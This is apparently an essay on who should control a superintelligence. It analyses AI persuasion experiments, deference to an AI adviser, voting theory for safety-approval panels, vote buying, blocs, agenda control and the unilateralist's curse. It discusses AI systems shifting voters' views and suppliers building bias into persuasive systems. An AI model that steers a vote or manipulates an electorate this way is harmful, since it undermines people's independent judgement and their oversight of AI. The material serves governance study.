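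When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about slow, permanent manipulation, but a persuader needs the effect to last only until the vote. A campaign could also repeat its conversations. However, participants had agreed to take part and were paid, and few voters would spend fifteen minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot.

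Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign has the same AI, the companies that supply it may still gain power because they decide which positions it will argue for. Equal access would protect an electorate from one campaign outspending another, but not from a bias that the supplier builds into the system everyone uses.

### Advice from the system that voters direct

An electorate that controlled a superintelligence would probably ask it for advice, since it would know more than anyone else. The argument for collective control assumes that the system carries out whatever people decide, but that assumption doesn't cover how the system affects their decision. Even an adviser that doesn't want to steer the vote must choose which facts to mention and how to describe the options.

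Suppose the system is right 95 per cent of the time about whether a proposal is sound, and voters judging alone are right 55 per cent of the time. Each voter is then more likely to be right by following the system. But if everyone follows it, the electorate is also right only 95 per cent of the time, because millions of votes repeat one opinion. If the same people judged independently, their majority would almost never be wrong.

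People would want a vote in order to catch the 5 per cent of cases in which the system errs. If the system drafted the proposal itself, the flawed reasoning that produced a bad plan is likely to make it recommend that plan too. By the earlier threshold, independent voters with a competence of 0.55 can no longer outvote the mistake if more than one voter in eleven follows the recommendation. Modest human judgement is valuable here because its errors have different sources from the system's, and deference removes that benefit.

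The system's advice may still be worth following. If voters judging alone would be right only 45 per cent of the time, a large electorate would almost always be wrong, and copying an adviser who is right 95 per cent of the time would be much better. Deference makes sense where people can check the adviser's record, as they could for predictions about electricity demand. It is harder to justify on questions such as whether the system's own successor is safe. There is no record to check, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament, people's accuracy on questions already settled was almost unrelated to their views of long-term risk. A superintelligent adviser would still need a record, because a very intelligent system could have a blind spot about itself, or values that differ from the voters'.

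Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, raise a different objection, which concerns AI tools that collect people's opinions and summarise a group's common ground. They recall Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who will govern. In their view, no collective will exists independently of the procedure that people use to express it, so even a perfect computer would have nothing to discover. They want people to use such summaries to suggest directions and to keep them out of binding decisions. They warn of collective overreliance, in which people come to mistake the output for the group's own judgement.

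This argument is strongest for open questions, such as what humanity should do with distant galaxies, where people would still be working out what they want as they discuss it. It is weaker where opinion is already firm. If 90 per cent of people oppose a proposal and would keep opposing it under any reasonable wording, a computer that reported this would be reporting a fact. The argument also gives no reason to reject the system's advice about facts.

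### Protecting independent judgement

The arithmetic for three leaders supports consulting several advisers, provided that their errors differ, but the evidence on AI models suggests that buying from several companies won't help much. Among the 349 models that Kim and colleagues compared, pairs gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, on average, when both erred. For two models from the same company, the rate was only about 7 percentage points higher than for otherwise similar pairs. Kim and colleagues conclude that using several models is "not a panacea". Asking one model to check another also has limited value, because a checker tends to approve wrong answers that it would have given itself. Advisers that rely on different evidence, such as separate teams of human inspectors, should add more than another chatbot would.

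Voters could also record their judgements before they talk to one another or to an AI. Lorenz and colleagues argue for collecting estimates without social influence, though in their experiment this preserved the spread of opinion without making the average more accurate. Forbidding discussion would waste information, since discussion and structured exchanges often improved estimates. The Delphi method combines private estimates with an exchange of information. Participants estimate privately, see a summary of the group's answers, and estimate again. From the first answers, organisers could see how widely opinions had differed and whether a few extreme guesses made the median a better summary than the mean. By comparing first and later answers, they could also see how many people changed their minds after consulting an AI, and in which direction.

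Other protections follow from the persuasion experiments. Limiting AI advisers to short, slow messages reduced their persuasiveness to that of expert debaters. A delay between the end of a campaign and the vote would let much of the persuasive effect fade, although people may forget sound arguments as quickly as misleading ones. Holding the same vote twice, several months apart, would make a brief surge of persuasion harder to exploit but would slow the decision. Better-informed voters might help a little, since AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0).

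Nobody has tested these measures in a real vote on AI. Separate first estimates and equal influence have the best experimental support, and that support comes from questions with known answers, such as trivia and crime figures.

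## Sincere and strategic voting

The results so far assume that voters report their own judgement. Voters who want different outcomes have an obvious motive to misreport it. But even voters who all want the correct result can sometimes do better by voting against their own evidence.

### Voting as if the vote were decisive

A vote changes the result only if the other votes don't already decide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror on a nine-member jury that decides by majority. She believes the defendant is guilty, but her vote matters only if her eight colleagues split 4–4, so she should ask what she would believe in that case. A 4–4 split would mean that four competent colleagues had judged him innocent, which should make her less sure of his guilt.

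Whether a juror should vote against her own impression depends on how sure of guilt she must be to convict. Suppose that each juror's private impression is right 60 per cent of the time, and that guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset. If her eight colleagues split 4–4, their impressions cancel out, and her own impression of guilt makes guilt 60 per cent likely. If convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, she should vote guilty, as her impression suggests. If she would convict only when 90 per cent sure, she should vote innocent whatever her impression.

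Most earlier proofs of Condorcet's theorem assumed that people vote sincerely. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed that it is not always rational for everyone to vote sincerely, even when all the voters want the better option to win. In their model, sincere voting by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. They concluded that nobody had yet satisfactorily explained why rational voters deciding by majority would always do better than individuals.

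### A panel with three vetoes

Suppose a new superintelligent system can be deployed only if all three members of a panel approve it. Each member runs a separate test of whether the system is safe, and each test is right 60 per cent of the time. Before the tests, the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and approving an unsafe system is as bad as refusing a safe one.

One member's test comes out "unsafe", and the other two members vote as their tests indicate. If either of them votes no, the system stays off whatever the third member does. The third vote is pivotal only if both of the others voted yes, which means that both their tests came out "safe". The chance of two "safe" results for the others and an "unsafe" result for the third member is

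- 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the system is safe
- 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 if it is unsafe

The probability that the system is safe is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.096) = 0.6, and the member should approve it despite the "unsafe" result.

The other members can reason in the same way. The table shows what happens as more of them approve regardless of their tests.

| Members who always approve | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Panel is right |
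|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 6.4% | 57.6% |
| One | 36% | 16% | 60% |
| Two | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Three | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If all three members always approve, the vetoes protect nobody. But this is not an equilibrium either. When the other two approve whatever their results, their votes carry no information, so a member whose own result is "unsafe" should think the system only 40 per cent likely to be safe and vote no. The encyclopedia makes the same point about the juror, whose reasoning works only if her colleagues don't reason the same way.

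*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* (2022) describes the problem as a social dilemma, in which individuals have an incentive to do something that harms the group. That label fits the panel badly, because the first member to approve regardless raises the panel's accuracy from 57.6 to 60 per cent, which is what everybody wants. The harm comes when all three fail to coordinate and do it at once.

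In a 1998 reply to Austen-Smith and Banks, Andrew McLennan showed that if voters share the aim of reaching the right decision, and Condorcet's theorem holds when they vote sincerely, then some equilibrium among strategic voters is at least as accurate as sincere voting. When the group uses the combination of voting strategies that gives it the best chance of being right, no member can improve that chance by switching, so nobody has a reason to switch. That combination is therefore an equilibrium, and it is at least as accurate as sincere voting because sincere voting is one of the available combinations.

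His result shows that the theorem can still hold, but it doesn't guarantee that voters will find the good equilibrium. Even if they do, a panel of three members who each have a veto decides correctly only 60 per cent of the time, the same as one member deciding alone. A majority vote would raise that to 64.8 per cent.

### When a wrongful approval is worse

If a wrongful approval is c times as bad as a wrongful refusal, a member should approve only when the system is more than c times as likely to be safe as unsafe. This ratio, the odds of safety, starts at 1. Each "safe" result multiplies it by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each "unsafe" result divides it by 1.5. Two "safe" results and one "unsafe" give odds of 1.5, and three "safe" results give 3.375.

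| Value of c | Evidence that justifies approval | Rule under which members can vote honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.67 and 1.5 | At least two "safe" results | Majority |
| Between 1.5 and 3.375 | Three "safe" results | Unanimity |
| Above 3.375 | None that three tests can supply | None that allows approval |

If a wrongful approval is twice as bad, the member with the "unsafe" result should therefore vote no, and the vetoes work as intended. In this model, honest voting is rational under the rule that makes the best use of honest votes, so a panel's designers can prevent strategic voting by matching the rule to the stakes.

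A panel can also give so many members a veto that some should not vote honestly. Suppose a wrongful approval is 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, so approval requires odds of safety above 50 to 1. Ten "safe" results give odds of about 58 to 1, so ten members with vetoes can vote honestly. With twelve members, if eleven approve and the last has the only "unsafe" result, the odds are still about 58 to 1, and the last member should approve too.

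Ten members who each have a veto and vote honestly would approve only 0.6 per cent of safe systems. A panel of 101 that needs 56 votes in favour would approve about 85 per cent of safe systems and about 0.1 per cent of unsafe ones. That threshold is only five votes above a bare majority, but it is enough because 56 "safe" results against 45 "unsafe" ones give odds of about 86 to 1 that the system is safe. However, this requires 101 tests whose errors are unrelated, which nobody is likely to have for a new kind of system.

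Correlated errors also weaken the case for ignoring one's own evidence. If the other two members of the panel of three relied on the same test, their approvals count as one "safe" result, and a member's own "unsafe" result leaves the odds even. If the two approved because their employer wanted them to, their votes are no evidence of safety. A member who suspects either should give much more weight to their own test.

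### Unanimous juries

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied pivotal reasoning to criminal juries. Their model shows that requiring unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person can rise as the jury grows. This is contrary to the common defense of unanimous verdicts, which holds that they protect innocent defendants but acquit more guilty ones.

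Strategic members compromise between voting honestly and always voting yes. In the equal-cost version of the safety panel, members with a "safe" result always approve, and members with an "unsafe" result approve about 33 per cent of the time. At that rate, approvals from the other two members are exactly enough evidence to offset one "unsafe" result, so a member with that result is indifferent between yes and no, and nobody gains by changing strategy. The same calculation for larger panels gives the following figures.

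| Panel size | Unsafe systems approved, unanimity with honest votes | Unsafe systems approved, unanimity with strategic votes | Safe systems refused, unanimity with strategic votes | Either error, majority with honest votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4% | 21.3% | 60.9% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 0.004% | 27.6% | 56.9% | 24.7% |
| 101 | almost 0 | 29.4% | 55.7% | 2.1% |

As the panel grows, each member becomes more willing to assume that someone else would have objected if the system were dangerous. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls this the "Jury Paradox". Anyone who thinks a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal would naturally require more votes to convict, yet under unanimity the chance of convicting an innocent person does not shrink to zero, however large the jury. Under any rule requiring a fixed share of votes short of unanimity, the chances of both errors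 fall to zero in the model as the jury grows.

The paradox is less alarming when the stakes are unequal. In the safety example, a very large panel that must vote unanimously approves 1/(1.5 × c)³ of unsafe systems and 1/(1.5 × c)² of safe ones. These shares are 30 and 44 per cent when c is 1, and 0.03 and 0.4 per cent when c is 10. If people regard a wrongful deployment as far worse than a wrongful refusal, a unanimity rule would therefore approve few unsafe systems, but it would also reject nearly every safe one.

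### Talking before voting

Real jurors talk to one another, which the models above leave out. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) added limited communication, which in the version published in 2000 is a secret, non-binding straw poll. If the three panel members share the same aims, each has an incentive to report their test result honestly in the poll. Everyone then knows all three results and votes for whatever they justify. If wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting are equally bad, the panel approves whenever at least two tests come out "safe", and so is right 64.8 per cent of the time even though each member has a veto.

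Coughlan also considered mistrials, in which a split jury leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal. A juror's vote can then be pivotal when everyone else votes to acquit, as well as when everyone else votes to convict. The juror therefore no longer has to assume that all the others saw evidence of guilt. Coughlan found that, under general conditions for each change, sincere voting is an equilibrium and unanimity then has a lower chance of error than any other rule. If a delay were acceptable, a safety panel could copy this by sending a split decision to a fresh panel with new tests.

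Straw polls become less reliable when members want different things. Suppose one member would approve with two "safe" results out of three, while another insists on three. If the first member's own test came out "unsafe", reporting "safe" might win the second member's approval. Coughlan proved that, in the standard model, honest pooling is not an equilibrium when members could still disagree after sharing everything they know. Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, describe a richer model in which the consistency of the pieces of information with one another also matters. In many cases in that model, full sharing followed by sincere voting is an equilibrium even though members may still disagree afterwards.

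Discussion also changes how much the voting rule matters. *Deliberative Voting* shows that when voters can deliberate, a large class of non-unanimous rules allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. If members settle the matter in discussion and then all vote the same way, no single vote can change the result, whether the rule requires 51 or 80 per cent. Unanimity is different because one person can always block. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity didn't appear to promote discussion as well as some people had thought, even though the power to block might seem to force the majority to listen.

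### Do people vote this way?

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) reports an experiment in which groups of three or six people decided a question analogous to guilt or innocence, by majority or unanimity, with or without prior discussion. Each participant saw private evidence that was right 70 per cent of the time. Under unanimity without discussion, participants whose evidence pointed to innocence voted to convict about 36 per cent of the time in groups of three and 48 per cent in groups of six. The equilibrium rates are 31 and 65 per cent.

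People voted strategically, roughly as the theory predicts, but unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, which contradicts Feddersen and Pesendorfer. This is partly because people in the groups of six voted to convict less often than the equilibrium predicts. All six would vote to convict an innocent defendant about 19 per cent of the time at the equilibrium rate, but only about 7 per cent at the observed rate. Careless votes also do less damage under unanimity, because one careful juror can still stop a conviction. The experimenters could account for both the individual and the group results with a model in which people make mistakes, but make costly mistakes less often.

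Participants in such voting experiments know exactly how reliable their evidence is, but no real safety panel would know this. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, withheld that information and found that people still voted strategically.

Ordinary voters may behave differently because they care about the act of voting as well as the result. As the encyclopedia points out, someone with even a slight preference for honesty has little reason to misreport when their vote is unlikely to matter. If a million other people each vote yes with probability one half, the chance of an exact tie is about 1 in 1,250, and if the probability is 0.51, it is effectively zero. A member of the panel of three is pivotal 26 per cent of the time. Strategic voting among people with shared aims is therefore mainly a problem for small panels, whose members can solve it by talking to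 each other.

### Exaggeration and the median

Voters deciding on superintelligence probably don't share the same aims. When aims differ, one voter can shift the mean by exaggerating, as in the earlier example about how long an AI may act without approval. If everyone can exaggerate, the result may be far from the average of what they want.

Suppose five people set the share of a superintelligence's computing capacity that goes to safety research by averaging their proposals. They want 10, 20, 30, 40 and 80 per cent, so honest proposals give a mean of 36. The person who wants 80 asks for 100, which raises the mean to 40. Those who want less respond by asking for 0. The votes settle when the first three people ask for 0 and the other two ask for 100, which gives a mean of 40. Nobody can then get a result they prefer by changing their own vote, but the ballots no longer show what share each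 person wants. The calculation that averaging ten people's proposals removes 90 per cent of the variance assumes honest proposals, whereas all five people here ask for a share they don't want.

The median of the honest requests is 30, and nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. The person who wants 80 is already above the median, so asking for 100 changes nothing, and asking for less than 30 could only move the result further from 80. The same holds in reverse for the people who want 10 and 20, and the person who wants 30 already has it. The median also beats any other number in a direct vote, for example winning against 40 by three votes to two.

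This argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they lie from it on either side. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that, for such preferences, the rules that treat all voters alike, use only their favourite points and never reward a false report are exactly those that take the median of the voters' points together with some fixed numbers chosen in advance. A group can choose these numbers to make the result more cautious. If the five people agree beforehand to add two ballots of 0, the median of the seven falls to 20. Raising the result above 20 would then take four of the five people instead of three, and exaggerating would still gain nothing.

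Preferences about superintelligence may not be single-peaked, because the safe choices might lie at both extremes, as in the earlier example of the inspectors. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three options as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Off | Partial inspection | Full inspection |
| B | Partial inspection | Full inspection | Off |
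| C | Full inspection | Off | Partial inspection |

Off beats partial inspection by two groups to one, partial inspection beats full inspection, and full inspection beats off. Every option loses to another, so none corresponds to the median.

### Controlling the agenda

A cycle like this gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes, because the option that enters last wins if the groups vote sincerely. For example, full inspection beats off in the first vote but then loses to partial inspection. This weakens Hawthorne's proposal to choose among several options by a sequence of two-way ballots.

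Strategic voting can help group C, which dislikes partial inspection most. If the group votes for off in the first round, off wins that round and then defeats partial inspection. But an organiser who expects this can choose another order. If full inspection enters last, voters who look ahead choose partial inspection in the first round, because it would win the final and off would lose. Richard McKelvey, one of the jury experimenters, proved in 1976 that when groups decide several issues at once, majority preferences usually cycle so widely that an organiser facing sincere voters can lead them to almost any outcome by choosing the order of votes.

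Agenda control also works without cycles. In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed a proposer who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose safety research currently gets no capacity, and the proposer wants it to get as much as possible. The five people who want 10, 20, 30, 40 and 80 per cent would settle on 30 under the median rule. But the proposer can offer 59 per cent and win, because the person who wants 30 prefers 59 to 0, as do the people who want 40 and 80. The worse the alternative to the offer, the more the proposer can get. A company that told voters they must accept its terms or let a hostile rival reach superintelligence first could obtain terms that nearly all of them dislike.

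Under averaging, even the range of permitted answers affects the result. If the organisers of the vote on computing capacity cap requests at 50 per cent instead of 100, the average settles at 30 per cent instead of 40 when voters exaggerate. The median is 30 per cent in both cases.

### Blocs

A bloc is a group whose members agree to vote the same way. Suppose 51 members of an assembly of 100 form a bloc and follow its internal majority. Then 26 people control 51 votes and therefore the assembly. If 14 of those 26 form a secret bloc of their own, they control the assembly, and its accuracy and moderation depend on them although all 100 members still vote.

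Blocs can also decide large elections. In the earlier example of the miracle of aggregation, 10,000 informed voters outweighed 990,000 who voted at random. A bloc of 10,000 voting together for a private interest would win just as easily, and the totals would look the same. The median rule gives no protection against a bloc with more than half the votes, because if its members all name the same number, that number is the median.

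Blocs are harder to hold together when ballots are secret, because members who disagree can defect unseen. Someone who owns many votes does not have this problem. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) describes decentralised autonomous organisations, which run largely on software and usually give one vote per token. In 17 of the 21 organisations sampled, fewer than ten token holders or delegates together held over half the voting rights. To study how well such organisations find correct answers, Strnad assumes that all voters want to find them, but acknowledges that ignoring malicious voters is unrealistic.

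### Buying votes

In most of these organisations, anyone can buy voting rights on the open market. Ordinary elections forbid this, and pivotal reasoning shows why. Suppose a proposal would cost each of a million voters $10,000. Even if the vote is so close that each voter has a 1 in 1,250 chance of deciding it, a voter who cares only about money should value their vote at $8. A buyer who pays $10 each for 500,001 votes spends about $5 million and imposes losses of $10 billion. By contrast, both sides gain in the moral trades described earlier.

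A buyer can pay even less by making the larger payment depend on the vote being decisive, a scheme that Ernesto Dal Bó analysed in 2007. Suppose a proposal would cost each of a committee's 101 members $1 million. The buyer promises everyone who votes yes $1,000,001 if their vote is decisive and $1 if it isn't. Voting yes leaves each member a dollar better off whatever the others do, so all 101 vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, and the buyer pays $101.

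The scheme fails if the buyer can't see how people voted, or if voters don't believe the buyer's promise. Secret ballots are therefore the main defence, though they make it harder to hold the members of a small panel accountable. Members could also refuse the money on principle, or agree among themselves to reject it.

Superintelligence would make the prize far larger. If control were worth $10 trillion, a buyer could pay 50 million voters $1,000 each for half of 1 per cent of the prize. A buyer could also offer shares in the winnings, which would require little money upfront. Votes would become more expensive too, but a voter in a huge electorate should raise their price only by the extra loss multiplied by their tiny chance of casting the deciding vote. The larger prize would also justify spending much more on organising blocs or gaining control of the body that writes the ballot. Because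 the result might be permanent, manipulators might need to succeed only once.

Large electorates have a clear advantage over committees because mass bribery is hard to hide. If each person who takes a bribe has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it, a buyer who needs to bribe two members of a three-person panel has a 0.2 per cent risk of exposure. With 10,000 recipients, exposure is almost certain. Exposure protects an electorate only if the result can still be annulled, and a superintelligence might carry out the decision before the bribery comes to light.

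## Whether collective decisions are less extreme

A group that often picks the wrong option might still produce fewer extreme outcomes than a single ruler. Whether it does depends on how many members must agree before the AI acts, and on whether their dangerous wishes have the same source.

### Five controllers

Suppose each of five people has a 5 per cent chance of wanting something that almost everyone else would call a catastrophe. A single ruler drawn from the same population would order the catastrophe with a probability of 5 per cent. If all five share control and any one of them can give the AI orders, the world is safe only if all five are harmless, so the risk is

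1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226

or about 23 per cent. If the AI obeys only a majority, at least three of the five must want the catastrophe. Assuming that their wishes are independent, the probability is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.0012

or 0.12 per cent. If all five must agree, it falls to about one in three million.

Unanimity looks safest only because the danger here comes from acting. The table also shows the risk when the AI must act to prevent a disaster, for example by stopping an epidemic, and each controller has a 5 per cent chance of refusing.

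| Votes needed before the AI acts | Chance of a catastrophic order | Chance that a vital order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 23% | almost 0 |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| Five of five | almost 0 | 23% |

The majority rule is the only one in the table that keeps both risks far below the 5 per cent of a single ruler.

These figures assume that the five people's flaws are unrelated. If one process selects all five, and has a 5 per cent chance of selecting people who all want the same catastrophe, the risk is 5 per cent under every rule. Most real groups would fall between these two cases. Suppose the process has a 1 per cent chance of selecting five dangerous people, and otherwise each member is dangerous independently, with a probability that keeps each member's overall chance of being dangerous at 5 per cent. A majority of the five would then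 order a catastrophe about 1.1 per cent of the time. A majority of a million people chosen by the same process would do so 1 per cent of the time, so almost all the remaining risk comes from the selection process.

### The unilateralist's curse

Letting any one person act is dangerous even when everyone has good intentions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom could carry out a project alone. Each estimates the project's value, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A harmful project will therefore go ahead if just one person overestimates its value badly enough. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced rabbits,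 but only one of them had to think it was a good idea for it to happen.

If each person has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful project to be beneficial, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which approaches 1 as N grows. Bostrom and colleagues call this the obverse of Condorcet's theorem. The average of many estimates tends to approach the truth, but the highest estimate moves further above it as the group grows, and under this arrangement the highest estimate decides.

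In their main example, the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. For a project whose true value is −1, p is about 16 per cent. The table shows the model's results for five people under different rules, and also includes a project whose true value is +1.

| Who decides | Harmful project goes ahead | Beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 16% | 84% |
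| Any one of five | 58% | almost 100% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five together | 0.01% | 42% |
| The average of five estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% |

The first two rows describe a real choice about who controls superintelligence. If five companies or states each control one, and each can start a dangerous project alone, the second row applies, even if all five are as careful and well-meaning as the single controller in the first. Correlated errors make majorities much less reliable, but they reduce the danger here. If all five rely on the same faulty analysis, they make the same mistake together, and the risk falls from 58 per cent towards 16.

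Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each person becomes less willing to act alone, by just enough to offset the unilateralist's curse. One way to do this is to reason like a pivotal voter. A person's decision matters only if everyone else has decided against the project, so they should ask how good the project is likely to be if their own estimate is the highest. If projects are worth zero on average, and both their values and the errors in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the best rule is to act only on an estimate above 0.54 when two people could act and above 1 when four could. With four people, this cuts the chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent.

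The remedy requires each person to know roughly how many others could act, and to trust them to be equally cautious. A majority vote doesn't need that trust, because one enthusiast can't start the project alone.

### A majority enacts the winning plan in full

In the five-controller example, majority rule blocks a rare wish. When extreme wishes are common, majority rule doesn't produce a compromise. Suppose an electorate must choose between having superintelligence run none of the economy and having it run all of it. If each voter is equally likely to favour either plan, a single ruler picked at random is equally likely to choose 0 or 100 per cent, and so is a majority of a million voters. The variance is 2,500 in both cases. Averaging the million voters' wishes would give a figure close to 50 per cent, which a vote between the two plans can't produce.

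If 60 per cent of people favour full automation, the single ruler chooses it 60 per cent of the time, and the large electorate almost always does. The variance of the electorate's decision is close to zero, so the outcome is predictable, but it is still one of the two extremes.

Majority voting favours moderate options when they are on the ballot, since the median voter's preferred option beats any other in a head-to-head vote if preferences are single-peaked. But parties often don't offer that option, as David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler found in a 2004 study of the US House of Representatives. They compared Democrats who had barely won their seats with Republicans who had barely won theirs. Their districts were very similar, but their voting records differed by nearly 50 points on a 100-point scale of liberalism. A few hundred votes could therefore swing a district from one party's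 programme to the other's, without a moderate option in between.

Assemblies can also be extreme without any party system. In 427 BC the Athenian assembly voted to kill every adult man in the rebel city of Mytilene and enslave the women and children. The next day it met again and narrowly reversed the decision. According to Thucydides, the ship carrying the new order arrived just in time to stop the massacre. The delay in carrying out the first vote saved the city, but a superintelligence might carry out such an order within minutes.

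### What governments' records show

Sah (1991) argued in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* that centralised societies should perform more erratically than others, even if they do equally well on average. He compared people in authority to investment managers who each look after an equal part of a country's wealth and act independently. Suppose each manager has an even chance of gaining 20 per cent or losing 10. The expected return is 5 per cent however many managers there are, but the standard deviation of the return is 15 percentage points with one manager and 1.5 with a hundred.

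Sah added that if a country's wealth and institutions fall below some minimum, growth suffers for many years, so a single bad dictator can cancel the gains from several good ones. A country with few rulers might choose them more carefully, but Sah thought this helps only up to a point, because candidates learn how to pass the selection process and nobody can foresee which qualities a changing society will need.

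Outcomes vary more when rulers choose their successors. Suppose a good leader picks a good successor 80 per cent of the time and a bad leader does so 40 per cent of the time. In the long run, two thirds of leaders are good. If two leaders each choose their own successor, both successors are bad 11 per cent of the time. If one of them chooses both successors, both are bad 15 per cent of the time. This is a small example of a result Sah reports from his work with Joseph Stiglitz, that centralised appointment makes the quality of an organisation's managers more variable.

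Sah's main model is a poor fit for a joint decision about superintelligence. In it, each manager controls part of the wealth, so one manager's mistakes affect only that part. That resembles a federation in which every region sets its own rules for AI in schools. A decision to deploy a successor system cannot be split up this way, because the system is either running or not. The model also does not support giving everyone their own superintelligence, because a bad manager in the model cannot destroy the other managers' shares. Sah's point about lasting harm applies much better to a joint decision about superintelligence.

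Almeida and Ferreira (2002) tested Sah's prediction in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*. They found that growth rates and some measures of policy vary more in centralised societies, both between countries and within the same country over time. Both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing economies were more likely to be autocracies. This is what the dampening claim predicts, but autocracies differ from democracies in many other ways. Some, for example, depend on a single export whose price could swing under any government.

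A 2005 study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken comes closer to isolating the leader's influence. They looked at national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. They compared growth in the years before and after the 57 deaths they could use. Growth changed by more than chance would explain when an autocrat died, but the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Across all the leaders, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

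So who rules matters more when the ruler faces fewer constraints. But democracies constrain their leaders through courts, parliaments, a free press and regular elections, and none of these studies shows that counting many votes would be enough without them. A referendum that permanently settled the rules for a superintelligence might have little of what makes democracies steady, because voters couldn't remove the people who campaigned for a bad result and start again.

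In another respect, the historical evidence probably understates the danger of a single ruler. Every autocrat so far has depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse, delay or do the job badly. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would need none of them, so the ruler's character could affect far more than a couple of percentage points of annual growth.

### Discussion can push groups to extremes

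Collective control would probably involve discussion, and psychologists have found that discussion can make groups more extreme. In 1961 James Stoner asked people how much risk someone should take in imaginary dilemmas, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid but uncertain one. After discussing the dilemmas in groups, they recommended more risk than they had alone. Later experiments showed that discussion usually pushes a group further in the direction its members already leaned, an effect called group polarization.

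In 2000 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which about 3,000 people, in some 500 mock juries, decided how much a company should pay as punishment for wrongdoing. The juries typically awarded more than their median member had favoured beforehand, and 27 per cent of them awarded at least the highest amount any member had first proposed. In a 2005 experiment, people from the liberal city of Boulder and the conservative city of Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. The Boulder groups moved to the left, the Colorado Springs groups moved to the right, and opinions within the groups became more alike.

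These results and the dampening claim can both be true, because the results compare a group's decision with the average of its members' opinions, while the dampening claim compares it with the decision of one person ruling alone. Suppose people's opinions about how much to let an AI do are normally distributed on a scale whose midpoint is 5, with a standard deviation of 2. A group of six discusses the matter and ends up 30 per cent further from the midpoint than its members' average.

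| Average opinion in the population | Chance that one person is above 9 | Chance that the group is above 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 31% | 46% |

If people don't lean either way on average, the six are far less extreme than one of them alone would be, even with polarization. If most people already lean strongly to one side, discussion makes an extreme result more likely than under a single ruler. Without polarization, the 46 per cent figure would be 11 per cent. A strong shared lean is especially likely in the close-knit groups that Forethought expects to seize power together.

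Evidence from outside the laboratory is more favourable to groups. In a 2010 study, Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira used bets from the Nenana Ice Classic, a lottery in which people guess the exact minute when the ice on an Alaskan river will break up in spring. Groups were less likely than individuals to make extreme guesses. Members who disagreed seem to have compromised, which is easy to do with a date but may be impossible with two incompatible plans for a superintelligence.

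Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, also show little sign of a general drift to extremes. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public, give it balanced briefing papers and put people in mixed groups with a trained moderator. Participants question experts and then record their opinions in private. In the 2019 event America in One Room, more than 500 registered voters from across the United States discussed issues that divided the two main parties. On most of the proposals with the sharpest partisan divisions, the two parties' supporters ended up closer together.

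Different methods probably explain much of the difference in results. The mock juries had to agree on a verdict, and the Colorado groups contained only people from one city. Deliberative polls mix people with different leanings and never ask the group to decide anything. A body that controlled a superintelligence could copy the polls' random selection, moderators and private ballots, but it would have to reach a decision. Campaigners would also have much more reason to influence its briefing papers.

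### Would one ruler be so dangerous?

The dampening claim matters less if a single ruler would probably behave well, as Herd believes. He thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that rulers have mostly been cruel because they wanted their subjects' labour or land, feared violent overthrow, and were lied to by their officials. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would face none of these pressures and could be generous while giving up almost nothing. Herd also expects that a secure ruler would become a better person over the decades through conversations with an honest and very capable adviser. He still puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 per cent under the people most likely to gain control, and stresses how unsure he is.

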